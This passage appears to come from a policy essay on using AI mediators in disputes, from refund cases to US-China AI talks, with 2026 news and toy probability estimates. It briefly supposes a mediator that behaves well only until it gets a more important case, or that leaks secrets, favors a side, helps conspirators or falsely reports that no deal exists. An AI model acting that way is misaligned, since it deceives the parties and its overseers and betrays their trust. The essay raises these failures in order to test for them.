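Another danger is that people will trust a mediator with large disputes because it did well in small ones. If it handled 1,000 refund disputes without a serious failure, they could be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious failure in similar disputes is below about 3 in 1,000. They would still know little about how it behaves when a foreign intelligence service is trying to deceive it, or whether it is behaving well only until it gets a more important case.

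The operators of an AI mediator could raise the stakes gradually, paying skilled people to try to trick it at each stage. That would be better than going straight from refund disputes to treaties, although paid testers still couldn't match everything a rival government might try. Lessons about running a mediator, such as how to handle complaints or replace a model without restarting every audit, may carry over to higher stakes better than the mediator's track record does.

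The remaining objection is that mediation takes people away from alignment experiments and software repair, where results are easier to check. Forethought suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already focus on speeding up helpful AI applications. But that figure covers every kind of tool Forethought recommends, so mediation's share could be small.

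Mediation also suits different people than alignment research does. Someone who has spent a career negotiating treaties may have little to add to an experiment on deception in language models. Hiring a few negotiators and economists would set alignment research back much less than moving a good alignment researcher into mediation. If a mediator helped arrange a pause, alignment researchers would also have more time.

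### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have begun talking about AI without an AI mediator. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November, but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

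Describing American aims on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

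Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

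This agreement is hard to assess. It doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

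Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details about their content or timing. There seems to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue in November.

No government appears to have proposed an AI mediator for these or any other talks. Bessent's principle wouldn't necessarily exclude one, because people would still be in command, at least formally, if officials read every proposal and could refuse it. An AI that ruled on violations or enforced a treaty would be much harder to reconcile with the principle. Even a mediator could embarrass leaders who have just promised human control, so they might prefer to use AI privately and present the results as their own.

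### Is trust in the AI what is missing?

Several obstacles to an American–Chinese agreement have nothing to do with whether an AI is trustworthy. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, who thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips has probably made AI safety talks less likely. She says Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and don't know whom they can talk to.

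Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, was slow to restrict exports of some Nvidia chips to China. He later played down the disagreement. The department's newest chip restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

A mediator can't find terms for a government that hasn't decided what it would accept. An AI facilitator might help the government decide. The Treasury and the Commerce Department could each tell it privately which restrictions they could accept, and only the American government would have to trust it. But a president may want to keep both departments unsure of what the decision will be, and then the facilitator couldn't settle the government's position.

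There may also be no deal to find. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the American government won't accept any limit that China's would also accept, even a perfect mediator can't produce an agreement.

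In other cases, governments lack evidence about what another country has done. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the possibility that AI agents from one country could get into sensitive systems in the other. Officials could use a hotline to say the intrusion was an accident, but the other side might not believe them. A confidential monitor that could examine the agents' records might help, if both governments believed the records were genuine.

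Some made-up probabilities show how these obstacles combine. Say there is a 20 percent chance that both leaders want a substantial agreement, a 50 percent chance that each government can then settle on a position, and a 30 percent chance that they can find a way to verify compliance. If there is a 10 percent chance that both would trust an AI mediator, the chance of getting everything is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 percent.

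Raising the chance of trust to 90 percent would make an agreement through the mediator nine times as likely, but the chance of one would still be only 2.7 percent.

Now suppose a serious AI accident frightens both governments, so that the first two chances rise to 80 percent each. The total is then 1.9 percent with a mediator they probably distrust and 17 percent with one they probably trust. Preparing a trustworthy mediator would be worth about six times as much in the crisis as it is now. The real probabilities would affect each other, and the governments could also reach an agreement without AI, but the example shows why it might make sense to work on trust before distrust becomes the main obstacle.

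Political obstacles can disappear faster than anyone can audit a model. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails to AI, but by November 20 he was announcing joint guardrails with China. The obstacles can also return quickly. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a more confrontational relationship between the two countries once the new Congress meets in January. A team that waited for both governments to want a mediator might have only a few months to build one.

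### When each decision would make sense

It already makes sense for researchers, philanthropists and AI developers to build and test mediators, as long as they don't just count signed agreements but also test whether the mediator favors one side, leaks confidential information, can be fooled by skilled liars or falsely reports that no deal exists. The tests should also include conspirators, to see whether the mediator helps them.

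Public or charitable money is easiest to justify for work that companies have little reason to do, such as independent tests and mediators designed for governments. The case for funding another contract-negotiation app is weak. Developers should not reward a mediator for changing people's minds.

**Using mediators in small disputes** makes sense for people who could recover from a bad result and whose secrets would be of little use to the other side. Two departments dividing a budget might qualify. Suppose a missed failure does five times as much harm as a success does good, and people catch half of the failures in time. The mediator can then fail up to two times in seven and still meet the alignment bar, according to the formula.

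An organization could first have the AI and a human mediator work on the same real disputes, but send the parties only the human's proposals. Reviewers could compare both sets of proposals before anyone relied on the AI. The parties also need a real choice about whether to use it. If an employer insists on using its own AI to mediate with a worker who needs the job, the worker's consent provides little protection, even though the dispute may look small to the employer.

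Relying on a mediator between rivals requires many more safeguards. Each side would need its own audit of the exact model used, protection for its secrets, its own advisers and a way to check whether the other side complies. The mediator should have no part in enforcement. Nobody has yet shown that these measures would be enough against a hostile government.

Two American AI companies could probably meet these conditions sooner than the American and Chinese governments. The companies share a legal system, and a regulator could watch for collusion, arrange independent audits and punish cheating. Even so, they should start by having the AI mediate one limited question, such as which safety experiments a pause would still allow, and negotiate the rest themselves.

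Rival governments could also start with something narrow. Each could tell a mediator which kinds of AI incident it would be willing to report, and the mediator could propose a definition of a reportable incident for the hotline. A bad definition might cause confusion, but officials could test it on past incidents and rewrite it. The mediator would learn something about what each government wants to hide, but much less than in talks about the size of their military AI programs.

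In a crisis, leaders may not wait for good evidence before using an AI mediator, because a deal only has to look better than the alternative. They might turn to whatever general-purpose model their officials already use. If researchers had tested AI mediators beforehand, leaders would at least know some of the ways these systems fail, and might have better evidence for refusing to use them.
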